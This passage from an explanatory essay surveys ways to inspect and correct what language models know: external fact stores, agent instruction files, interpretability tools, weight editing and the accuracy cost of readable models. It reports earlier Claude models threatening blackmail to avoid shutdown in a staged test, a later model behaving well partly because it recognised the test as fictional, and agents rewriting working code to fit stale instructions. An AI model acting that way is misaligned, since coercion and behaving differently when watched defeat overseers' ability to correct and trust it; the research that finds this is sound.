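Suppose the batch has only two questions. If f·q is 0.8 for the matching question and 0.6 for the other, the loss is about 0.06. If both are 0.8, the scores do not distinguish the questions, and the loss is about 0.69. Training therefore moves f towards the matching question and away from the others. A similar loss compares the question with all the facts. The computer averages the two losses and adds a quarter of that average to the masked loss.

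After training, Feldman and colleagues ran the network over the documents again and saved its hidden state at each marked fact as the key for that fact's entry in the store. Wikipedia alone produced about 240 million entries, and adding a large collection of educational web pages brought the total to about 2.2 billion. New documents can be added the same way, without changing the network. With its store attached, a Co-LMLM answers factual questions far more accurately than an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same text.

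### One fact from lookup to deletion

Suppose a Wikipedia article wrongly gives Napoleon's birth year as 1768. A Co-LMLM writes "Napoleon was born on" and then the marker that opens a lookup. Software compares the hidden state at that marker with the stored keys, and the closest key belongs to the entry from the faulty article. Their similarity is above the required 0.7, so the software inserts "August 15, 1768" and the model repeats the date in its sentence.

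A historian who doubts the date can see the text the lookup returned and the article it came from. The historian changes the value to "August 15, 1769" and leaves the key as it is. From then on, every lookup that reaches this entry returns the right date. This knowledge override needs no retraining and leaves the rest of the store unchanged.

However, the store has a separate entry for each place where the annotator marked the fact. If a second article repeats the misprint, a differently worded sentence may retrieve that entry instead, so the historian has to find both entries. The store also cannot work out what follows from a correction. In a system of logical rules, correcting the year of birth would correct any age calculated from it. In the store, a statement that Napoleon died aged 52 is separate text and stays wrong until someone changes it to 51.

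The effect of deleting an entry depends on which similar entries remain. Suppose the historian deletes every entry for Napoleon's date of birth, and the closest remaining key is for his brother Joseph's. If the similarity is 0.75, the software inserts Joseph's date into a sentence about Napoleon. If it is 0.65, the software inserts nothing, and the model continues from its weights alone.

Feldman and colleagues tested deletion with a benchmark of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. After they deleted the entries for 5% of this material, a statistical test found no significant difference between the model's responses on that material and those of a model that had never trained on it. The edited model kept its other abilities. After deletion from the older LMLM, the weights still produced the deleted answer in only 0.11% of the 12,228 cases examined in *Auditing Forgetting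 in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026). Invented authors are an easy case, though, because no other document mentions them.

### Text files that agents read

The models that these researchers trained from scratch have fewer than 400 million parameters. Much larger models already use a simpler kind of store, an ordinary text file of standing instructions. Developers write the file for a *coding agent*, which is a language model with software that lets it read and change files and run programs. The file is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent's software adds it to the prompt at the start of each session. It might explain how to run a project's tests or which library to use for dates. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that more than 60,000 public projects have one.

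These files are among the easiest knowledge bases to inspect. Those in the benchmark that Gloaguen and colleagues built average 641 words, which anyone on the project can read in a few minutes. Editing a line takes seconds, and the change applies to every later session. But as with RAG, the file only adds to what the weights contain, and the agent can ignore it.

Agents rarely look for rules that their software doesn't load. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents real programming tasks from projects with written rules about AI contributions. The agents opened the file with the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs. This count excludes rules in AGENTS.md, which the agents' software loads automatically.

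Loading rules into the prompt improved compliance with some but not others. When Yang and colleagues copied a rule about disclosing AI assistance into the automatically loaded file, two of the agents disclosed it in about 77% of runs, up from about 40%. When the file instead contained a ban on AI contributions, which other projects had adopted, one agent declined the work in 3 of 30 runs and the other three never did. Unlike the disclosure rule, a ban requires the agent to give up the task.

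Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied agents' everyday work in 268 projects. Where they could, they wrote a small program to check each instruction against the code changes agents had made. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% of them never.

These figures are rough. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and when Voria and colleagues examined a sample of their checking programs, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. Some programs were too strict, for example requiring a filename that the instruction gave only as an illustration. Others counted a change as compliant when the instruction was irrelevant to it. Many instructions also can't be checked from the finished code, which does not show, for example, whether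 an agent ran a required tool before submitting it.

Gloaguen and colleagues reported a more favourable result from controlled tasks, where agents followed the files' instructions well. However, the files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved, and they raised the cost by over 20%. Agents can also write these files themselves with a built-in command, but in the same tests they solved significantly more tasks with files written by developers.

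Rearranging the file may not help much. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions in which an agent had to begin every function it wrote with a specific comment. Compliance was not detectably affected by the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the instruction's position, splitting the instructions across several files, or adding a second file that contradicted the rule. The odds of compliance did tend to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, by about 5.6% per function, though the decline was uneven.

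Agents can also follow an instruction file that no longer matches the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, created 40 small projects with outdated instruction files. For example, a file might specify one format for progress messages when all the existing code used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex changed the code already in the project to fit the outdated file, and 17 of these runs left the project failing its own tests.

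Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of them. Adding one sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This unusually effective knowledge override suits projects where the file is outdated, but it could do harm where the file is right and people want the agent to change old code.

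People can enforce important rules outside the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance reached 88.3%, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. This restores some of the reliability of an expert system, whose engine applied every rule it held, but it only works for rules that a program can test.

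### Billions of entries

Lookups insert text from a Co-LMLM's store automatically, but the store, unlike a short instruction file, is too large for anyone to read in full. At one minute per entry, reading 2.2 billion entries would take one person about 18,000 working years.

Feldman and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to check a sample of 790 marked facts, and examined several of the documents themselves. For 76.1% of the facts, the marked text, question and reworded answer were all correct. Most of the rest had minor faults, such as too few marked words, but about 11% of the sample were duplicates or not real facts. Sampling like this estimates how many entries are bad, but people still have to find them.

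Each lookup displays the entry it used and its source, which makes outputs much easier to check without reading the whole store. However, people can check an output only after the system has produced it, so this does not meet the inspection requirement.

A smaller store is a better reply. A hospital could index only its own treatment guidelines, have specialists read every entry, and leave the network unchanged. It would also need to decide what happens when a lookup finds nothing. A Co-LMLM then continues from its weights, which nobody has checked. The older LMLM returns "unknown", which is safer in principle, but Zhao and colleagues had not trained their models to handle it.

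### Text that people can read, found by a query they can't

When a Co-LMLM was asked who directed *The Photo*, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then began describing a photography magazine. A reader can see that these entries are wrong, but the model retrieved them using a hidden state, a list of numbers that doesn't show why they were chosen.

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers to questions about obscure subjects and found that 45 were wrong. In 32 of these, the lookup returned the wrong text. In 12, the model never looked up the answer, and in one it retrieved the right text but failed to use it. The readable store therefore rarely caused the error, so correcting its entries would fix few of these answers.

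Supporters can reply that a person only needs to read the returned text and its source to judge whether the text fits. A written query would reveal more. Feldman and colleagues built a version that writes a question in words before each lookup, but it was less accurate on all five factual tests and took about 13 times as long to form a query. A faster option might be to compare the hidden state with those of several written questions, since training places each query near the question it matches. The closest question would suggest what the query was for, but this explanation would be post hoc and might not be faithful.

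### Knowledge that does not separate into facts

A more basic objection is that much of what a language model needs to know cannot be split into entries. Feldman and colleagues told Gemini not to mark anything that readers could deduce or that every educated adult knows. Gemini was to mark the date of the Battle of Gettysburg, for example, but not the statement that Paris is the capital of France. They also told it to skip dictionary definitions and routine actions, such as a firefighter putting out a fire. Whatever Gemini leaves unmarked stays in the weights by design, and if the network learns some of it wrongly, there may be no entry to correct.

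Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to extend beyond facts about particular entities. Co-LMLM can cover a somewhat wider range, because a piece of text can describe what a process does as well as when someone was born. From the same Wikipedia text, it stored about 240 million items, compared with about 145 million for an improved version of the older design. RAG can supply longer explanations, and Feldman and colleagues found that adding it to a Co-LMLM improved the model's scores.

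Supporters can also argue that this division puts the facts most likely to need correction in the store. Names, dates and legal limits change often and are easy to get wrong. Common knowledge stays in the network because it changes slowly and helps the network interpret everything else. The argument is good when applied to a reference work, where most errors concern particular facts.

The case for an external store is weaker for a system that makes judgements. In the pneumonia study, the pattern that asthmatics were less likely to die existed only across thousands of cases. No single patient's record stated it, so an annotator looking for facts would have found nothing to mark. Language models learn patterns about people, jobs and illnesses in the same way, a little from each of many ordinary sentences. A person can add a contrary statement to the store, but the pattern remains in the weights.

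## Training for performance first, then testing, reading and editing the network

The companies that build the most capable language models mostly accept that patterns like the asthma one will end up in the weights, and look for such faults after training.

### The case from tested results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in medicine by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation of how it works. They rely on evidence that patients who take these drugs do better. London argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and that when it is, explaining a result can matter less than producing it reliably and checking that it is real.

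A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. When a randomised trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo. The reasoning behind the treatment was easy to follow, but doctors learned it was wrong only through the trial. A doctor could likewise be wrong to trust a curve because it looks medically sensible.

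Tests also work on any model. A hospital can compare a rule list, an additive model and a neural network on the same patients without understanding any of them, and use whichever does best.

Most tests of AI systems don't meet the standard of drug trials, which give a treatment to randomly chosen patients and follow what happens to them. The pneumonia team could test only on old hospital records, where the asthma pattern improved the predictions. A randomised trial of sending patients home might have exposed the danger, but only by sending some asthmatics home and waiting for them to get worse. The team found the pattern by reading a rule, without harming anyone.

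### What tests leave out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of requests. It will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 and n is 3,000, this is about 5%, so 3,000 straight passes are only just enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand at the usual 95% confidence level. At that failure rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give 1,000 harmful answers in that time.

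The calculation assumes the tests are a random sample of real requests. More tests of the same kind will find rarer failures, but they won't show what happens in situations the testers didn't think to include.

People who test language models can also use as evidence the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) gives reasons to expect this evidence to become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This expected decline is one of Lindsey's main arguments for inspecting a network's internal activity directly.

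### Written principles that shape the weights

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

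The document also defines who may instruct a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what OpenAI and the developer allow. A "chain of command" explains which instructions take priority when they conflict.

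All of this is a specification, but it gets into the network very differently from the way a rule got into MYCIN. In one common training method, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a grader scores each one against the relevant principle. The grader may be a person or another language model with the principle in its prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. The first is 0.4 above the average and the last is 0.3 below it, so the computer adjusts the weights to make the first more likely and the last less likely, in proportion to those differences. It repeats this for many requests.

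The principle therefore affects the weights only through the scores. If the grader misunderstands the principle, the network learns the misunderstanding. If the training requests don't include a certain kind of situation, the network's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from other cases.

Once training ends, the network no longer uses the document, so editing the document does not change the network. Deleting MYCIN's rule about tetracycline would change its next consultation, but when OpenAI retired much of the Model Spec's detailed style guidance, existing models kept any habits they had learned from it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods to instil it. A developer who wants a change sooner can put the text in the prompt, where it works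 like an AGENTS.md file, but the model may not follow it.

Anyone can read the Model Spec, but it describes what OpenAI wants from its models, not what a particular model has learned. The October revision may widen this gap by replacing detailed rules with broad values. OpenAI says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions run out, which is a sensible reason for the change. But checking whether an answer shows care takes a judge, and judges disagree, whereas a short program can check whether an answer follows a formatting rule.

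### Reading single neurons

A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, from the hidden state. It multiplies that number by a fixed list of numbers, its *output vector*, and adds the result to the hidden state for later layers to use. A concept in Steerling-8B contributes by the same arithmetic. But Guide Labs chose what the known concepts stand for, whereas ordinary training lets a neuron take on whatever role reduces the error.

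For years researchers doubted that most neurons represented anything a person could name. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever they won't interfere. Researchers therefore began training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few *features* from a long learned list. They hoped each feature would have a single meaning.

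Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) says that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations for people to read, and many features concern only syntax or particular words. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried averaging the hidden state over a whole message before extracting features. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The usual features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest feature from the averaged state concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

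A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a message 77% of the time. But they were worse for telling messages apart. The judge picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the usual features.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of two people who found the original example of superposition, and now believes that the field misread it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are already readable units. The early image network InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

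Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some jobs that seem unrelated are connected by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

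These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used an older model and weaker tools, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with more controlled tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A person trying to understand an output can therefore concentrate on the strong activations, which short descriptions also fit best.

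AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. To check the descriptions, Tigges and colleagues gave them to a language model that had no other information about the neuron:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- It guessed the neuron's activation at each token, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. Switching a neuron off makes the network's predictions worse, and putting the guessed activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
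- It wrote new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most informative, because a description can pass it only by capturing what the neuron contributes. The descriptions would work less well for searching real text than the 95% suggests. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of the others, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each true one. Random text also makes the comparison easy, so a description such as "medical writing" might pass even if the neuron fired only on warnings about dosage. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

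### Where a fact is

To correct a fact in a network, a person needs to know where the network stores it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, approached this by examining what each neuron adds to the hidden state as well as what makes it fire. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

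One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, which is traditionally attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. The results on facts were more mixed. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

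This helps with inspection more than with correction. A reader may be able to trace the several routes the model uses at once to identify the author of the fourth Gospel. But unlike a Co-LMLM's store, the model has no single entry to change, and switching off the "John" neuron would interfere with its recall of every John that depends on that neuron.

### Reading what a model could put into words

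*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic's researchers in July 2026, presents a different way to read the hidden state, called the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text, so it can list words that the model never writes.

For a given layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a tiny change to the hidden state there would change the final layer's hidden state, at the same token and at every later one. They averaged the results over positions in 1,000 prompts:

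J_ℓ = average of (change in final hidden state ÷ change in hidden state at layer ℓ).

J_ℓ is a table of slopes with one row and one column for each number in the hidden state. To read a new hidden state h, the computer multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and applies the model's normal output layer, which scores every token. The reading consists of the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose that raising one number in the hidden state by 0.1 raises the eventual score of "spider" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three prompts. The average slope is 2. If that number is 1.5 in a new text, it adds 3.0 to the lens's score for "spider", ignoring the rescaling. Averaging over many prompts makes the reading general, because it captures what a hidden state tends to lead to rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

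Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6. In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern while the model was answering four questions, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and Yuan.

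Like any reading of a trained network, the lens gives a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's worry about faithfulness applies to it. These swaps check faithfulness directly, because replacing the listed word would not change the answer if that word played no part in the computation.

The researchers also recorded the network's internal pattern for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into a part built from a few of the lens's word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but replacing it with the same part of another concept's pattern put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder with equal strength did so in 5%.

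The readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the total variation in the hidden state. When the researchers removed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. So the lens seems to read a small part of the network that matters a great deal for deliberate reasoning.

Much of what a network has learned operates outside that part. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. A learned tendency to rate asthmatics as low-risk might be just as automatic and never appear in the lens as a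 word.

The lens also misses concepts that don't match a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A word's absence from the lens's list is therefore weak evidence that the network isn't using the concept.

### Using readings to check tests

Even so, such readings can show when a test result means less than it seems to. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it handled email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

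The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for these and similar words, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its perfect score had depended partly on signs that the situation was staged, which real emails would not contain. Someone who saw only the test results could not have known this.

Another tool describes a model's hidden states in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to write the description and a second copy to rebuild the hidden state from it. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Leaving out important information makes rebuilding harder, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

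Sentences can express much more than a list of single words, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. It doesn't penalize a false detail if the second copy can still rebuild the hidden state from the rest of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods when they used the tool in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

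In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such methods. But the team does not consider the methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had described a similar move away from full explanation a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

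This modest claim fits the evidence better than a promise to read everything a network has learned. A monitor that catches some bad behaviour is worth using alongside tests. But like other post-hoc explanations, it does not meet the inspection requirement, because it cannot reveal a pattern that no text has yet triggered.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Someone who has found a false fact in a network can try to correct it by changing the weights directly. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats part of a layer as a lookup table. The layer's neuron activations at a given token form a key, k. A grid of weights, W, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

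Suppose a model writes that landlords have 90 days to return a deposit, and the correct figure is 30. The edit takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues scrambled the model's input for the subject of a sentence, then restored the hidden state in one place at a time to see where this brought the right answer back. For facts about named things, the middle layers at the subject's last token mattered most.
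2. Find the key. The computer runs the model on the subject after several different openings and averages the activations. Call the result k*.
3. Find the new value. The computer searches for an output, v*, that makes the model write "30" instead of "90".
4. Change W so that k* now produces v*.

If every key has length 1, the simplest way to do the last step is

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ,

where k*ᵀ is the key written as a row. Mathematicians call this a *rank-one* update, because every row of the added grid is a multiple of the same list of numbers. For any other key k, the output becomes

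Wk + (k*·k)(v* − Wk*).

The product k*·k is the overlap between the two keys. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. A fact whose key has an overlap of 0.6 receives 60% of the change, whether or not the editor intended this.

All numbers in the table below are invented. The lead is the score for "90" minus the score for "30", and the edit lowers the lead by 8 for the deposit. In this example, 90 days is the correct answer for the other two facts, and the layers after the edited one pass the change on unaltered.

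| Fact | Overlap with the edited key | Lead of "90" before | Lead of "90" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to return a deposit | 1.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Notice for ending a tenancy | 0.6 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| Time to appeal a parking fine | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The model now gives the right answer about deposits and a wrong one about notice. It still gets the parking fine right, but its probability for the correct answer, counting only "90" and "30" as options, has fallen from 95% to 80%.

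The real ROME formula reduces such side effects by accounting for which keys are common. It replaces k*ᵀ with (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where C is a table of how strongly the parts of a key occur, alone and together, in a large sample of text. Dividing by C makes the edit depend more on what is unusual about the deposit's key. Suppose the whole overlap of 0.6 comes from one component that all legal time limits share, and its average squared size in ordinary text is six times that of the other components. The notice period then receives (0.6/6) ÷ (0.6/6 + 0.4) = 0.2 of the change instead of 0.6, and the model still gives the correct notice period.

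Later methods build on the same arithmetic. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues also introduced in 2022, calculates a joint update for thousands of facts and spreads it over several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2024, protects a sample of existing knowledge by removing from the update any direction that the sample's keys use. In the simplified version, this means using only the part of the deposit's key that does not overlap with the notice period's key, which leaves the notice period unchanged. But the update has to be 25% larger to have its full effect on the deposit, and it may disturb other facts outside the sample.

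The work on neurons helps explain why side effects can be hard to foresee. In the simplified version, the edit changes each neuron's output vector by v* − Wk* times that neuron's activation on the edited fact. If a neuron is strongly active on that fact, its output also changes in every other text that activates it. If an edit about the fourth Gospel changed the "John" neuron, it could also affect what the model writes about password cracking, and an editor who tested only questions about the Bible would miss this.

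Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it further, which is called *unlearning*. In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. A model that fails a test on a subject may therefore still contain knowledge of it.

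Weight editing lets people override a model's knowledge even when its structure isn't readable. But it works only on faults that someone has already found and can state as a subject with a new value. The deposit period fits that form, but the asthma pattern does not, because changing what the model writes after the word "asthma" might not change its risk estimates.

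## What readable structure costs in accuracy

Developers who train an opaque network first and look for faults afterwards usually assume that a readable design would be noticeably less accurate. Rudin thinks this assumption is mostly false where the inputs already mean something to people, as in medical and court records. Both sides have sound general arguments, but the size of the loss has to be measured.

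### What the two arguments prove

Let A be a class of readable models, such as all additive models, and let B be a wider class that contains A. Write R(f) for the average error of a model f on new cases. Then

lowest R(f) in B ≤ lowest R(f) in A,

because anyone choosing from B could pick the best model in A. The two sides are equal if the best model in B happens to be readable. If each input affects a patient's risk separately, for example, an additive model loses nothing.

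The loss can also be very large. Suppose each of two drugs is dangerous only when taken without the other, and all four combinations of taking or not taking them are equally common. An additive model with no term for the pair can do no better than give everyone a risk of 50%, while a small decision tree gets every case right.

The inequality concerns the best model in each class, which nobody has. A computer has to choose a model using limited data, and it makes more mistakes when it has more models to choose from. A model's error therefore has three parts:

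error = unavoidable error + loss from restricting the class + loss from choosing with limited data.

As an invented example, suppose the unavoidable error is 10%. With a small dataset, the additive model might lose 2 points to restriction and 1 to the choice, for an error of 13%. The wider class might lose nothing to restriction but 4 points to the choice, for an error of 14%. With far more data, the losses from the choice might fall to 0.1 points for the additive model and 0.4 for the wider class, for errors of 12.1% and 10.4%. The small-dataset case shows how a readable model can be more accurate in practice without contradicting the inequality.

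The opposing argument takes its name from *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name in 2001 for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

R(f) ≤ lowest R + ε.

Rudin, Lesia Semenova and others argue that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. Guide Labs credits Semenova and colleagues with showing that such sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures.

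This makes a good readable model likely but does not guarantee one, since a large set could consist entirely of opaque models. The argument also depends on the size of ε. An increase of one percentage point in the error rate may be too small to detect in a study of 400 patients, but it means 10,000 more mistakes in a million cases.

The most accurate model can therefore be opaque even when a readable one comes within ε of its accuracy. When people disagree about how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, they disagree about how large ε has to be on the tasks they care about.

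The Rashomon argument also creates a problem for post-hoc explanations, because even a perfectly faithful one describes only the model that training happened to produce. Guide Labs cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which explanations of almost equally accurate models contradicted each other, with the same input raising the prediction in one model and lowering it in another. Either explanation could mislead someone who wants to know about the disease and not just about one model of it.

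### A plot without measurements

The best-known picture of the dispute is a plot from the explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It shows a trade-off between learning performance and explainability. The labels "Today" and "Tomorrow" separate existing methods from the better ones the programme was meant to produce. The explainability axis is marked "notional" because the plot illustrates an idea and doesn't report measurements.

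The plot probably became standard because it gave writers a reusable image of a common belief. Belle reprinted it in a 2019 article for biochemists to illustrate the view that opaque methods are more accurate. Belle kept the word "notional" in the caption and reported that critics considered the plot ill-defined. Belle also thought readable methods seemed to be catching up where opaque ones had done better.

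Critics of graphs that plot accuracy against explainability have a point, because explainability has no agreed unit. A decision tree's position on the explainability axis would depend on whether it had four leaves or a million. One curve also can't describe both tables and photographs, so researchers have to measure the loss of accuracy separately for each kind of data.

### Tables of named inputs

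Readable models are most likely to match the accuracy of opaque ones on tables, where each column already has a meaning. An additive model was as accurate as any opaque model tried on the main pneumonia dataset, but one dataset is weak evidence about tables in general.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports 386 comparisons on four collections of classification datasets. The comparisons include the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, and two kinds of opaque model. XGBoost and CatBoost add up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which can combine any of the inputs. TabICLv2 is a *tabular foundation model*, a network already trained on many other tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

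The table below gives average accuracy in percent. The last column weights each collection by its number of datasets.

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) | All 386 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| XGBoost | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
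| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.5 |

The additive model is about 1 percentage point less accurate than CatBoost overall. Most of that difference comes from one collection, TALENT, and the additive model is very slightly ahead on BeyondArena. Rudin's view therefore holds up well when the comparison is with boosted trees. The additive model is 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, a newer foundation model, so it makes 35 more mistakes per 1,000 cases, or about 22% more than TabICLv2 makes.

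The choice of readable model makes a bigger difference than either gap. Logistic regression is 5 points behind the additive model, so someone who tried only logistic regression would greatly overestimate the accuracy lost by using a readable model.

Readable models lose more accuracy when the task is to predict a quantity, such as a price. On 119 datasets of this kind, Eisenberg and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the spread of the true values. The additive model's error averaged 0.601 on this measure, about 12% higher than CatBoost's (0.537) and 25% higher than TabICLv2's (0.479).

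These results come from small tables, with a limit of 1,600 training rows per model. With more rows, boosted trees should benefit more from their extra flexibility, so their lead might grow. TabICLv2 had already learned from other tables, so part of its lead comes from extra training data and not from being opaque. That extra data should matter less when the new table has plenty of rows, so TabICLv2's lead might shrink.

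Each test set had at most 400 rows. For a model that is right 81% of the time, the margin of error on 400 rows is about 4 points in either direction. The average over hundreds of datasets is much more precise, but a hospital with one small table often couldn't tell which of these models is more accurate.

Eisenberg and colleagues ran the comparison to introduce their own method. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that such comparisons can unintentionally favour the new method, so its lead over the additive model may be overstated. There is less reason to doubt the gap between the additive model and CatBoost, since neither was the method being introduced.

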